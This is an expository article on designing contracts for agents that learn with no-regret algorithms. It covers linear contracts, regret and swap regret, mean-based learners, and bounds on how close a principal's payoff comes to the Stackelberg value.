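# Contract design when the agent is a no-regret learner

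## Contracts, regret and the classical solution

Contract theory is the branch of economics about how to pay someone for work that the payer cannot watch. The *principal* pays, the *agent* takes a costly action, and a *contract* fixes in advance a payment for each outcome that both can observe. For example, a brand that hires a social media influencer can count views and sales, but it cannot see how much care went into the post. Unless the payments are right, the agent may not do what the principal wants, and the principal has no direct way to find out. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses the influencer example and adds a newer one, in which a company pays an AI agent by the success of a marketing campaign instead of by the token.

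The classical theory assumes that the agent reads the contract, works out what each action would earn on average, and takes the best one. But most working relationships last for many rounds, and many agents, human or software, learn which actions earn the most by trying them and tracking the results. A *no-regret learner* is an agent of this sort whose average payoff, over a long run, is about as good as if it had always taken the single best action.

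Researchers have proposed several ways for a principal to pay a no-regret learner. She can keep the classical contract and wait for the agent to settle on the right action. She can change the payments over time to profit from the agent's slow adjustment. Or, if she does not know the agent's costs at first, she can learn alongside it. All of these approaches build on the same one-shot model.

### The one-shot model

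The agent has $n$ actions to choose from. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$. Outcome $j$ is worth $r_j$ to the principal, who pays the agent $t_j$ when it occurs. She sees the outcome and never the action, so the payments can depend only on $j$. Write $R_i = \sum_j q_{ij} r_j$ for the reward that action $i$ brings on average, and $P_i = \sum_j q_{ij} t_j$ for the average payment. If both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, then

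- the agent's expected payoff from action $i$ is $P_i - c_i$;
- the principal's expected payoff is $R_i - P_i$.

The payments cancel in the sum, leaving $R_i - c_i$, the *welfare* of the action. So a contract steers the agent towards one action and divides that action's welfare between the two parties.

The principal can only get the agent to take an action that is *incentive compatible*, meaning at least as good for the agent as every other action under the payments on offer. The contract must also meet the *participation constraint* (also called "individual rationality"), which requires that the agent do at least as well as its *outside option*. This is what the agent would get by not taking part, and the basic model sets it to zero. Most work on learning agents also imposes *limited liability*, which means that the agent never pays the principal, so every $t_j$ is zero or more. Dütting,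 Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), a survey, describes the principal as the wealthy party.

Limited liability makes participation automatic in the one-shot model. One of the agent's actions costs nothing, so the agent can always take that action and collect whatever comes, which is never negative. (What participation ought to mean for an agent that is still finding out what its actions are worth is much less clear.)

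Limited liability also keeps the problem from becoming trivial. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues point out in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) that without it, a principal who faces a risk-neutral agent could "sell the project" by charging the agent an up-front fee and handing over the entire reward. The agent would then bear the whole cost and receive the whole benefit, so it would pick the action with the highest welfare. The principal would set the fee equal to that welfare and lose nothing by being unable to see the action. Older models usually rule out this sale by assuming a risk-averse agent, who will not pay full price for an uncertain reward. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen treat limited liability and risk aversion as serving the same purpose.

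### Linear contracts and a running example

A *linear contract* pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the principal's reward, so $t_j = \alpha r_j$. If the agent takes action $i$, the agent gets $\alpha R_i - c_i$ and the principal gets $(1-\alpha)R_i$.

When a project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing, the principal loses nothing by restricting herself to linear contracts. Suppose a contract pays $t_F$ for failure and some larger amount $t_S$ for success. If the principal takes $t_F$ off both payments, she lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount whatever it does, so the agent's choice stays the same and she saves $t_F$. Only a payment for success remains, and that is just a share of the reward. (A contract that pays more for failure than for success encourages idleness, and the principal does at least as well by paying nothing.)

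Now put the actions in order of cost and suppose that each of them is the agent's best choice at some share. The agent prefers action $i$ to the next cheaper one when $\alpha R_i - c_i$ exceeds $\alpha R_{i-1} - c_{i-1}$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the share at which the agent is indifferent between the two, the *breakpoint*:

$$\alpha_{i-1,i} = \frac{c_i - c_{i-1}}{R_i - R_{i-1}}$$

This is the extra cost of the better action divided by the extra reward it brings. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches to a better action at each breakpoint. Between breakpoints, raising the share doesn't change the agent's action, so the principal pays more and gains nothing. To find her best share, she therefore needs to check only zero and the breakpoints.

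The example below comes from Guruganesh and colleagues. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0. The agent can do nothing, make a small effort, or make a large one.

| | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Welfare | Breakpoint at which the action begins | Principal's payoff there | Agent's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
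| Action 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Moving from action 1 to action 2 costs the agent 1/6 and raises the chance of success by 1/2, so the first breakpoint is a share of 1/3. Moving from action 2 to action 3 costs another 1/3 and raises the chance by another 1/2, so the second breakpoint is 2/3. The principal earns an average of 1/3 per round at either breakpoint, because she keeps 2/3 of a reward that arrives half the time at the first and 1/3 of a reward that always arrives at the second. She earns less at any share in between, because the agent still takes action 2 and she keeps less of the reward. At a share of 1/2, for example, she earns 1/4.

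The *best static value*, written $R^*$, is the most the principal can earn per round when she fixes one contract and the agent best responds to it. Game theorists call it the Stackelberg value. In this example, $R^*$ is 1/3, and the principal earns it under either of the two contracts. The agent earns nothing under the first and 1/6 under the second, so total welfare rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

In the same example, limited liability lowers the principal's payoff. If she could sell the project to the agent for a fee of 1/2, the agent would keep the reward of 1 and take action 3 at a cost of 1/2, and she would receive the entire welfare of 1/2. Under limited liability she has to leave the agent 1/6 to get action 3, because a smaller share would make action 2 more attractive.

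At a share of exactly 2/3, the agent is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, and the classical theory assumes that it then chooses the one the principal prefers. A learning algorithm won't necessarily break ties this way, so papers on learning agents have the principal offer slightly more than the breakpoint, which makes action 3 strictly better for the agent at almost no extra cost to the principal.

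With more than two outcomes, the best linear contract may not be optimal. In a three-outcome example from a survey by Dütting and colleagues, the rewards are 0, 1 and 7, and the best linear contract earns the principal 3, while a contract that pays the agent 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise earns her 3.5. The second contract works because the top outcome is the best evidence of effort, occurring with probability 5/6 under the hardest action and 1/2 under the next hardest. With $n$ actions, the best contract can earn up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one. However, designing the optimal contract requires exact knowledge of the costs and probabilities, and the contract can change a lot when these change a little. It also sometimes pays the agent less for a better result. The survey cites a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll showing that a principal who knows only some of the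 agent's possible actions, and wants the best guarantee against whatever the others may be, should offer a linear contract. Much of the work on learning agents considers only success-or-failure projects or linear contracts, which is a real but well-motivated restriction.

### Repeated contracts with a rational agent

Suppose the two parties now play this game $T$ times. A *static contract* offers the same terms in every round, and a *dynamic contract* may change them. A fully rational agent faces a far harder problem here than in the one-shot game, because its best action in one round depends on how the result will affect the terms in later rounds.

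The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. In the running example, an agent that conditions its choice on the record of successes and failures has 1,023 situations to plan for over just ten rounds. With three actions available in each, it has $3^{1023}$ possible plans, a number with 489 digits. The principal has similar freedom, since she can make each payment depend on the whole history.

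The best-known result on when optimal contracts over many periods become simple is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that past earnings do not change its attitude to new risks, and it receives a single payment at the end. The best payment is a linear function of a few counts, one for each kind of event, and the number of counts stays the same however many periods there are. For a project that can succeed or fail, the payment depends on how many successes there were, not when they came. The paper also solves a continuous-time version, in which the agent controls the average growth rate of a randomly fluctuating output. The solution there has the same form as that of a one-shot problem with a linear contract.

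Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed the linearity of the optimal contract partly to the agent's many opportunities to game a more complicated one. If a firm pays a bonus for reaching fifty sales by December, a salesperson who gets there in October can stop working, and one who has only ten sales by then may as well give up. If the firm instead pays the same amount for each sale, the incentive is the same every day.

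The simplicity depends heavily on the assumptions about the agent's preferences. Sannikov (2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, let the agent consume its pay as it goes and become harder to motivate as it grows richer. The principal can commit to any rule that maps the past path of output into pay. Sannikov showed that she needs to keep track of only one number, the agent's *continuation value* $W$, which is the total future utility that the contract promises it. That number moves according to

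$$dW = r\,\bigl(W - u(c) + h(a)\bigr)\,dt + r\,Y\,\bigl(dX - a\,dt\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, $u(c)$ is the utility of current pay, $h(a)$ is the cost of effort $a$, and $dX - a\,dt$ is the difference between actual output and the average output under the recommended effort. The first term describes how the principal's promise to the agent grows with interest and shrinks as she fulfills it. The second term provides the incentives. The larger $Y$ is, the more a good result today raises the agent's future utility, and the harder the agent works. But a large $Y$ also exposes a risk-averse agent to risk, for which the principal has to compensate it, so she picks the smallest $Y$ that induces the effort she wants. Her profit, as a function of $W$, then solves a second-order differential equation.

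Over short periods, the resulting contract is close to linear, much like that of Holmstrom and Milgrom. Over long periods, Sannikov found complicated, nonlinear patterns of wages and effort. The relationship can also end in two ways that a linear contract would not suggest. If $W$ falls to zero, the principal stops paying permanently, because an agent that does nothing would still value any prospect of future pay, which would make $W$ greater than zero. If $W$ climbs high enough, she retires the agent on a constant income, because motivating a rich agent costs more than its work brings in.

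In their 2005 textbook on contract theory, Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont called optimal repeated contracts "too complex to be descriptive or prescriptive for incentive contracting in reality". Guruganesh and colleagues start from this remark. It is perhaps a little harsh on Sannikov, whose contract reduces to one state variable and one equation. That simplicity helps whoever solves the model, but the agent still has to know how all its future pay responds to output today. The principal has to know the agent's utility function and how noisy output is, and has to commit to the contract for as long as the relationship lasts.

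### Why researchers turned to learning

A new employee seldom knows how much effort the job takes or what the boss will count as good work, and the standards may change over time. Guruganesh and colleagues give this as the typical case, along with credit scoring, where the firm that sets the incentives deliberately keeps the formula secret. An agent that does not fully know its contract cannot optimise against it, but it can try different actions and keep track of the results.

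Some field evidence suggests that people behave like this, though it comes from auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Denis Nekipelov and others on advertisers who bid for placement on the search engine Bing. For most of the bidders, some value per click would make their bids consistent with no-regret learning. However, the researchers inferred that value separately for each bidder, and bidders who arrived at sensible bids in some other way would pass the same test. The test also doesn't show which learning rule the bidders used, which greatly affects what a principal can do. When the agent is software, the evidence matters less, because someone chose the algorithm and can look it up.

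A no-regret learner chooses actions based on its past payoffs, whereas a rational agent chooses them based on the payoffs it expects under the contract. The learner also does not consider how its behaviour today might change the terms it is offered later.

### Regret and swap regret

In the repeated model with a learning agent, each of the $T$ rounds has three steps: the principal offers a contract, the agent's algorithm picks an action, and a new outcome is drawn at random. The principal may fix the sequence of contracts beforehand or adjust them between rounds.

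After each round, the agent may get one of two kinds of feedback. With *full feedback*, it learns the payoff every action would have given, perhaps by watching others who took those actions. With *bandit feedback*, it learns only the payoff of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns nothing about the machines he doesn't play. Bandit feedback makes learning slower because the agent has to spend some rounds checking actions that look bad.

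*Regret* measures how well the agent did against a simple alternative. Let $u_{i,t}$ be the payoff that action $i$ would have brought in round $t$, and let $i_t$ be the action the agent actually took. Then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(u_{i,t} - u_{i_t,t}\bigr)$$

Regret is the difference between the total payoff the agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round and the total payoff it actually earned. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that expected regret per round tends to zero. The comparison holds the contracts fixed, even though the principal might have offered different ones if the agent had behaved differently.

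*Swap regret* sets a harder test. It lets the agent revise its record action by action: "whenever I played 2, I should have played 1 instead", and so on for every action at once. If $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, then

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(u_{\pi(i_t),t} - u_{i_t,t}\bigr)$$

and a *no-swap-regret* algorithm keeps this quantity small relative to $T$ as well. Any such algorithm is also no-regret, because "replace everything with action $i$" is one of the rules that $\pi$ can express.

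The converse fails, and the running example is enough to see it. Let the principal offer a share just above 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing for the second half, a simple case of what the literature calls a free-fall contract. Suppose the agent takes action 3 while the pay lasts and action 2 afterwards. Ignoring the sliver above 2/3, the payoffs per round are these:

| | First half | Second half | Average over all rounds |
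|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Always action 3 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| The agent: action 3, then action 2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

The agent averaged 0, and no single action would have averaged more, so it has no regret. Yet in half of the rounds it took action 2, at an effort cost of 1/6, and earned nothing. Taking action 1 whenever it took action 2 would have saved 1/6 in each of those $T/2$ rounds, so its swap regret is $T/12$, which grows linearly in $T$. Ordinary regret does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with an alternative that takes action 1 in the good rounds too.

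No-regret and no-swap-regret algorithms can differ only when the agent has at least three actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that with two actions, every no-regret algorithm is also no-swap-regret. Apart from changing nothing, there are only three replacement rules: turn everything into action 1, turn everything into action 2, or exchange the two. Ordinary regret covers the first two rules. The gain from the third is the sum of the gains from the first two, so if neither of those grows in proportion to $T$, the sum doesn't either. With more actions, the agent needs an algorithm designed to avoid swap regret, and Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one.

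### Mean-based algorithms

An agent that goes by cumulative totals will keep making an effort almost to the end, even after the pay has stopped, because action 2 still has the highest total. At the halfway point, actions 2 and 3 have each built up a total of about $T/12$, against 0 for action 1. Each later round takes 1/2 off the total of action 3 and 1/6 off that of action 2. Action 2 is soon clearly ahead of action 3, and its total takes the whole second half to fall back to zero.

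Braverman and colleagues gave this kind of behaviour a precise definition. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total payoff that action $i$ would have earned up to round $t$, and let $\gamma$ be a small positive number. An algorithm is *$\gamma$-mean-based* if, whenever some other action $j$ is ahead of $i$ by more than $\gamma T$, so that $\sigma_{j,t} - \sigma_{i,t} > \gamma T$, it plays $i$ next with probability at most $\gamma$. It is *mean-based* if this holds for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds and $\gamma = 0.01$, an action that trails by more than 10,000 in total payoff has at most a one per cent chance of being played next.

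Several of the standard algorithms fit the definition:

- *Multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge, needs full feedback. It plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the action's total so far and $\eta$ is a small step size.
- *Follow the perturbed leader*, also for full feedback, adds random noise to each total and plays whichever action comes out on top.
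- *EXP3* is the counterpart of multiplicative weights for bandit feedback. It uses the same exponential rule on estimated totals, since the agent never sees what the other actions would have paid.

The first of these is easy to check. With a million rounds and a step size of 0.001, an action that trails by 10,000 has a weight $e^{-10}$ times that of the leader, or about 1 in 22,000, far below the one per cent allowed. EXP3 needs a slightly adjusted definition because its estimates are noisy, but the same idea applies. EXP3 also has small regret. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ for $K$ actions, which for three actions and a million rounds is roughly 1,800 (up to a constant factor), or less than 0.002 per round.

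Mean-based and no-regret are separate properties, although the popular algorithms have both. A rule that always plays the action with the highest total is mean-based, but an opponent who can predict it can make it choose badly in every round, which is why the standard algorithms randomise. No algorithm can be both mean-based and no-swap-regret. In the example above, any mean-based agent plays action 2 for nearly all of the second half because that action has the highest total, and its swap regret is about $T/12$. An agent that guarantees no swap regret has to drop action 2 soon after the pay stops, while that total is still the highest.

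## The case for paying a learning agent as if it best responded

The differences between learning algorithms matter only when the contract changes. If the principal offers the same terms in every round, each action's expected payoff stays the same, so an agent with low regret must choose the action with the highest payoff in nearly every round. The classical theory assumes this behaviour. The principal can therefore compute the classical contract, raise the agent's share slightly to break ties, and collect about $R^*$ per round without knowing which algorithm the agent runs.

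In the long run, the principal also can't earn more than $R^*$ against an agent with no swap regret, or against any no-regret agent with only two actions, however she varies the payments. The classical contract is the right one for these agents, but we still need to know how long it takes for this limit to hold.

### What a fixed contract secures

Suppose the principal in the running example offers a share of 0.7 in every round, slightly more than the breakpoint of 2/3. The agent expects 0.2 per round from action 3, about 0.183 from action 2 and nothing from action 1. Playing action 2 for a round therefore adds 1/60 to its regret, and playing action 1 adds 1/5.

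If the agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 3,000, it can take action 2 in at most 180,000 of them, or action 1 in at most 15,000. The principal loses more in the first case. If the agent takes action 2 in 180,000 rounds, the project succeeds in 91 per cent of all rounds, and the principal, who keeps 0.3 of each success, earns 0.273 per round, which is 18 per cent less than $R^*$.

The shortfall shrinks as the relationship gets longer. The standard algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so over 100 million rounds the same agent would have regret of about 30,000 and could take action 2 in at most 1.8 per cent of the rounds. In general, if the intended action beats every other by a margin $g$, the agent can stray from it in at most $\text{Reg}(T)/g$ rounds. With more rounds the principal can also use a smaller margin, lowering the share towards 2/3 and raising her payoff towards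 1/3. Guruganesh and colleagues treat it as a simple observation that, in the limit, a static contract with a no-regret agent is the same as the one-shot game with an agent that best responds.

These figures assume the agent makes the mistakes that hurt the principal most. A mean-based agent with $\gamma = 0.001$ will usually do better. At a share of 0.7, action 3 earns the agent 1/60 more than action 2 in every round, so its total lead reaches the required 1,000 after 60,000 rounds. From then on, the agent takes action 2 at most once in a thousand rounds.

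### Why an agent with no swap regret caps the principal at R*

Deng and colleagues proved that in general two-player games, a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Guruganesh and colleagues extended this result to contracts. Sorting the rounds by what the agent did shows why it holds.

Let $q_a$ be the fraction of rounds in which the agent took action $a$, and let $\bar\alpha_a$ be the average share that the principal offered in those rounds. Payoffs are linear in the share, so both parties earn the same in total as if the share had been exactly $\bar\alpha_a$ each time. The principal's average payoff is then

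$$\sum_a q_a\,(1-\bar\alpha_a)\,R_a$$

If the agent has no swap regret, it could not have gained by replacing $a$ with another action in the rounds where it played $a$, so $a$ is a best response to the average contract $\bar\alpha_a$ over those rounds. The principal's average payoff in those rounds, $(1-\bar\alpha_a)R_a$, is therefore what she would earn from the static contract $\bar\alpha_a$, which is at most $R^*$. Her overall payoff is a weighted average of these payoffs across actions, so it is also at most $R^*$.

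In the free-fall example of the previous section, the average share over the rounds in which the agent took action 2 was zero, and action 2 is not a best response to a share of zero. An ordinary no-regret guarantee does not rule this out, which is how a changing contract can earn more than $R^*$ from a mean-based agent.

With two actions the gap closes, since no regret then implies no swap regret. If we remove action 3 from the running example, $R^*$ is still 1/3, which the principal earns by offering a share of 1/3. If she tries the same trick on a mean-based agent, offering 2/3 for the first half and nothing for the second, the agent keeps taking action 2 without pay until the end, as in the three-action case. She earns 1/6 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 1/3, because the extra she pays in the first half offsets what she saves in the second.

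In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) show that the principal can't beat $R^*$ in the long run, even if she knows the agent's algorithm and the probabilities with which it will choose its next action before she sets the terms for each round. She can sometimes beat $R^*$ if the agent has private information.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) also proves a converse, that for any algorithm that fails to keep swap regret low, there is some game in which an opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to $T$. The proof takes a sequence of payoffs on which the algorithm has swap regret $R$ and builds a game around it in which the opponent gains at least $R/2$. This game gives the opponent $2^N$ actions when the learner has $N$, and it need not look like a contract. So the converse doesn't show that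 a principal can profit from every such agent in every contract problem, and the two-action case shows that this is false.

### Learning as an approximate best response

We can learn little from a limit about a relationship of a given length. Lin and Chen worked out how far the principal's payoff can be from $R^*$ after $T$ rounds, in a model that also covers Stackelberg games and Bayesian persuasion (where an informed sender decides what to reveal to a receiver, who then acts). They replace the learning agent with a one-shot agent that makes small mistakes.

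Suppose first that the principal keeps one contract throughout. The learner is then equivalent to a one-shot agent that picks actions at random, with the frequencies the learner used. Both parties earn the same on average, and the learner's regret per round equals the amount by which the random choice falls short of the best response. For example, an agent with regret of 3,000 over a million rounds is equivalent to a one-shot agent that gives up 0.003 on average. Call this amount $\delta$. The principal can look for the contract that earns her the most when such an agent acts in the way that is worst for her, and offer it in every round. She needs to know an upper limit on the agent's regret, but not the agent's algorithm.

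If the contract changes over time, this equivalence fails for ordinary regret but still holds for swap regret. The argument groups rounds by the agent's action, as before. Each action is an approximate best response to the average contract over the rounds in which the agent took it, and the agent's losses from not best responding exactly, averaged over all rounds, equal the swap regret per round.

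For contracts, Lin and Chen obtain a floor on what the principal can guarantee against any no-regret agent, and a ceiling on what she can earn from a no-swap-regret agent:

$$\text{floor} = R^* - \frac{4\,r_{\max}}{\sqrt{G}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}} \qquad\qquad \text{ceiling} = R^* + \frac{r_{\max}}{G}\cdot\frac{\text{SReg}(T)}{T}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest average reward of any action, and $\text{SReg}(T)$ is the swap regret. For each action, some contract must make it beat all the others by at least $G$. In the running example, a share of 0 makes action 1 the best by 1/6, and a share of 1 makes action 3 the best by 1/6. Action 2's margin is largest at a share of 1/2, where it beats both of the others by 1/12, so $G = 1/12$ if the principal uses linear contracts.

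The bounds require that no action be weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the other actions is at least as good for the agent under every contract. The floor also requires regret per round below $G/2$, and the ceiling requires swap regret per round below $G$. Since payments in a contract have no natural upper limit, Lin and Chen describe each contract by the average payment it gives to each action and cap these averages at $r_{\max}$.

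### Why the floor is further away than the ceiling

The lower bound contains a square root that the upper bound lacks, which makes a large difference when $\delta$ is small. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.003, its square root is about 0.055.

The square root arises because $\delta$ is only an average. An agent that loses 0.003 on average might lose 0.003 every time, or it might lose 0.06 one time in twenty. The principal can protect herself against all mistakes up to some size $\Delta$ by making the intended action better than the rest by more than $\Delta$, at a cost to her proportional to $\Delta$. The agent can still make larger mistakes, but with probability at most $\delta/\Delta$, since otherwise its average loss would exceed $\delta$. She might lose most of a round's reward each time. Her total loss is thus of order $\Delta + \delta/\Delta$, which is smallest when $\Delta$ is about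 $\sqrt{\delta}$. The loss is then also of order $\sqrt{\delta}$.

The same averaging doesn't help the principal get far above $R^*$. If the share is 0.001 above 2/3 and the agent takes action 2 by mistake, the agent loses 0.0005 and the principal loses about 1/6. If the share is 0.001 below 2/3 and the agent takes action 3 by mistake, the agent again loses 0.0005, and the principal gains about 1/6. But nearly all of that gain only makes up for her having offered too small a share, and she ends up just 0.001 above $R^*$. To get further above $R^*$, she has to underpay by more, and the agent then loses proportionately more from its mistake. In this example, she gets at most 2 above $R^*$ for each unit that the agent loses.

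To put numbers on both bounds, suppose again that there are a million rounds. Lin and Chen point to bandit algorithms whose swap regret is of order $n\sqrt{T}$ for $n$ actions. With three actions and a constant of one, swap regret is 3,000, or 0.003 per round. Ordinary regret is never larger than swap regret, so we can use the same figure for the floor.

| A million rounds, $\delta = 0.003$, $R^* = 0.333$ | Lin and Chen's general bound | The running example worked out directly |
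|---|---|---|
| Floor | below zero | 0.273 |
| Ceiling | 0.369 | 0.339 |

The general floor is useless here because it allows a loss of 0.76 when the principal has only 0.333 to lose. It guarantees her a positive payoff only after about 27 million rounds. The constants have to cover every problem that fits the model, and they are far too pessimistic for this one. The rates are a better guide. When regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, halving the possible loss at the floor takes sixteen times as many rounds, but halving the possible gain at the ceiling takes only four times as many.

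Lin and Chen show that the square root is unavoidable in general, using an example from Bayesian persuasion, not from contracts. A sender wants a receiver to act, and the receiver wants to act only if the state of the world is good, which has a probability $\mu_0$ of less than 1/2. The sender's best plan is to recommend acting in all the good cases and in equally many bad ones, so that a receiver who best responds acts with probability $2\mu_0$. But the receiver is then indifferent, and small average losses let it ignore many of the recommendations. If its losses average $\delta$, the sender can secure no more than

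$$2\mu_0 - 2\sqrt{2\mu_0\,\delta} + \delta$$

With $\mu_0 = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.003$, the sender's payoff in the published persuasion example falls from 0.6 to about 0.518. The same formula holds in our running example, where the best share against the most damaging agent that loses $\delta$ on average leaves the principal with exactly $R^* - 2\sqrt{R^*\delta} + \delta$, as long as $\delta$ is small. So the square-root loss also occurs in contracts.

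The principal cannot guarantee that she will escape the loss by varying the contract. Lin and Chen prove that for every plan she might adopt, some no-regret algorithm limits her to the value she could secure against average mistakes of half the permitted size. The algorithm makes the most harmful small mistakes for as long as she follows the plan, and switches to a standard algorithm if she departs from it. Its designer would have to know her plan in advance and want to hurt her, so such an algorithm would be unusual in practice. The floor is therefore probably not a good forecast of what she will earn, though a cautious principal can rely on it as a guarantee.

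### Paying above the breakpoint

At a breakpoint, the smallest mistake can lead the agent to choose the worse action. The principal can guard against this by paying more than the breakpoint, but it is hard to decide how much more. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study an agent that may take *any* action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best, and a principal who plans for the worst of these. They call a contract designed this way robust.

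Their recipe starts from the optimal classical contract and moves every payment a fraction $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the way towards the principal's full reward, so $t_j$ becomes $(1-\sqrt{\delta})\,t_j + \sqrt{\delta}\,r_j$. For a linear contract, this raises the agent's share from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \sqrt{\delta}\,(1-\alpha)$. They credit the idea to earlier work by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen.

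Under the new contract, the agent's payoff from any action is its old payoff plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times what the principal would have earned from that action under the old terms. An action that would have cost the principal $D$ now costs the agent at least $\sqrt{\delta}\,D$. Since the agent tolerates a loss of at most $\delta$, $D$ can be at most $\sqrt{\delta}$. The principal also gives away a fraction $\sqrt{\delta}$ of her payoff. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the two losses total at most $2\sqrt{\delta} - \delta$.

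This bound does not depend on $G$, whereas the corresponding guarantee for general Stackelberg games gets worse as $G$ shrinks. In those games, the leader's value can jump when the follower's tolerance exceeds $G$. In a contract, the principal can always move the payments in the direction of her own reward, and her value changes continuously with $\delta$.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues limit the agent's loss in each choice, whereas a learner's regret limits only the average. But each step of the argument holds for averages as well, so the recipe also protects a principal who offers the adjusted contract to a no-regret learner in every round. If she moves the payments by a general fraction $\eta$, she secures at least

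$$(1-\eta)\left(R^* - \frac{\delta}{\eta}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{\delta/R^*}$, which gives her $R^* - 2\sqrt{R^*\delta} + \delta$. This is the value from the running example, but it holds for every contract problem with $\delta < R^*$, with no condition on $G$. For a million rounds and $\delta = 0.003$, she raises the share from 2/3 to about 0.698 and is guaranteed 0.273 per round.

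Guarding against an agent that never loses more than $\delta$ in any single choice often costs the principal much less. In the running example, the principal can use the lower breakpoint and offer 1/3 plus $2\delta$, or 0.339. Doing nothing is then worse for the agent than action 2 by $\delta$, and the principal earns 0.330. The three actions are far enough apart that a small mistake cannot do much harm. These gaps don't protect the principal from a learner, because it can mix actions. If it takes action 3 most of the time and action 2 occasionally, the result is in effect an action between the two.

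When there are many closely spaced actions, the agent does not need to mix. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct a problem in which all actions are free and their chances of success rise in small steps to 1. Whatever the principal pays, some action is within the agent's tolerance of the best but noticeably worse for her. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent reduces her payoff from 1 to about 0.81, which is the largest loss the general bound permits as the number of actions grows.

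Robustness also guarantees the agent a minimum payoff. If the agent earned less than $\delta$ under the contract, doing nothing would be within its tolerance, and the principal could earn zero. So whenever a robust contract earns the principal anything, the agent gets at least $\delta$ and the principal gets at most the maximum welfare minus $\delta$.

The recipe is simple but not always optimal, as the share of 0.339 shows. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best robust contract. This is surprising because the corresponding problem is NP-hard in Stackelberg games and in persuasion. The algorithm guesses the agent's best action and, among the actions within the agent's tolerance, the one that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then either fall outside the tolerance or be no worse for the principal than that guessed worst action. Choosing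 between these two conditions for every action would normally produce exponentially many cases. In a contract, however, which condition is easier to satisfy depends only on whether the action's welfare is above or below a single threshold. Sorting the actions by welfare therefore leaves $n+1$ cases for each guess, and each case is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. With three actions, there are 36 linear programs.

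### How long the limit takes

In general games, a leader's payoff can take a very long time to approach the Stackelberg value. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that no-swap-regret learners are not "manipulable", meaning that a leader can't keep a constant advantage per round over that value, but it also warns that convergence to the value may be very slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes mean-based no-regret algorithms against which a player needs exponentially many rounds to get close to the Stackelberg value.

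In contract design, by contrast, the lower bound of $R^* - 2\sqrt{R^*\delta} + \delta$ depends only on $R^*$ and the agent's regret, so a principal whose agent has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ doesn't face an exponentially long wait unless the constant in that regret is enormous. The same adjustment of payments also gives an upper bound. Suppose the principal earned $U$ from an agent that loses $\delta$ on average. If she moved the payments by a fraction $\eta$, an agent that best responds would give her at least $(1-\eta)(U - \delta/\eta)$, which can't exceed $R^*$. The best choice of $\eta$ then shows that $U$ is at most $R^* + 2\sqrt{R^*\delta} + \delta$. For small $\delta$, this bound is weaker than Lin and Chen's when $G$ is large and stronger when $G$ is tiny.

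The number of actions still matters, especially for the ceiling. The best regret rates that Lin and Chen cite are of order $\sqrt{nT}$ for ordinary regret and $n\sqrt{T}$ for swap regret. With 100 actions, a million rounds and constants of one, ordinary regret is 0.01 per round and swap regret is 0.1. If $R^*$ is 1/3, a fixed contract guarantees the principal about 0.23 at that level of ordinary regret. At that level of swap regret, the ceiling is about 0.80, more than twice $R^*$, so a million rounds may be too few for the agent's choice of algorithm to protect it.

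## The case for changing the contract over time

The ceiling of $R^*$ holds for agents with no swap regret, which the standard mean-based algorithms don't guarantee. Against a mean-based agent with at least three actions, the principal can sometimes earn more than $R^*$ per round by changing the contract over time, and her advantage per round does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. Deng and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens in some games, but left open how to find the best plan.

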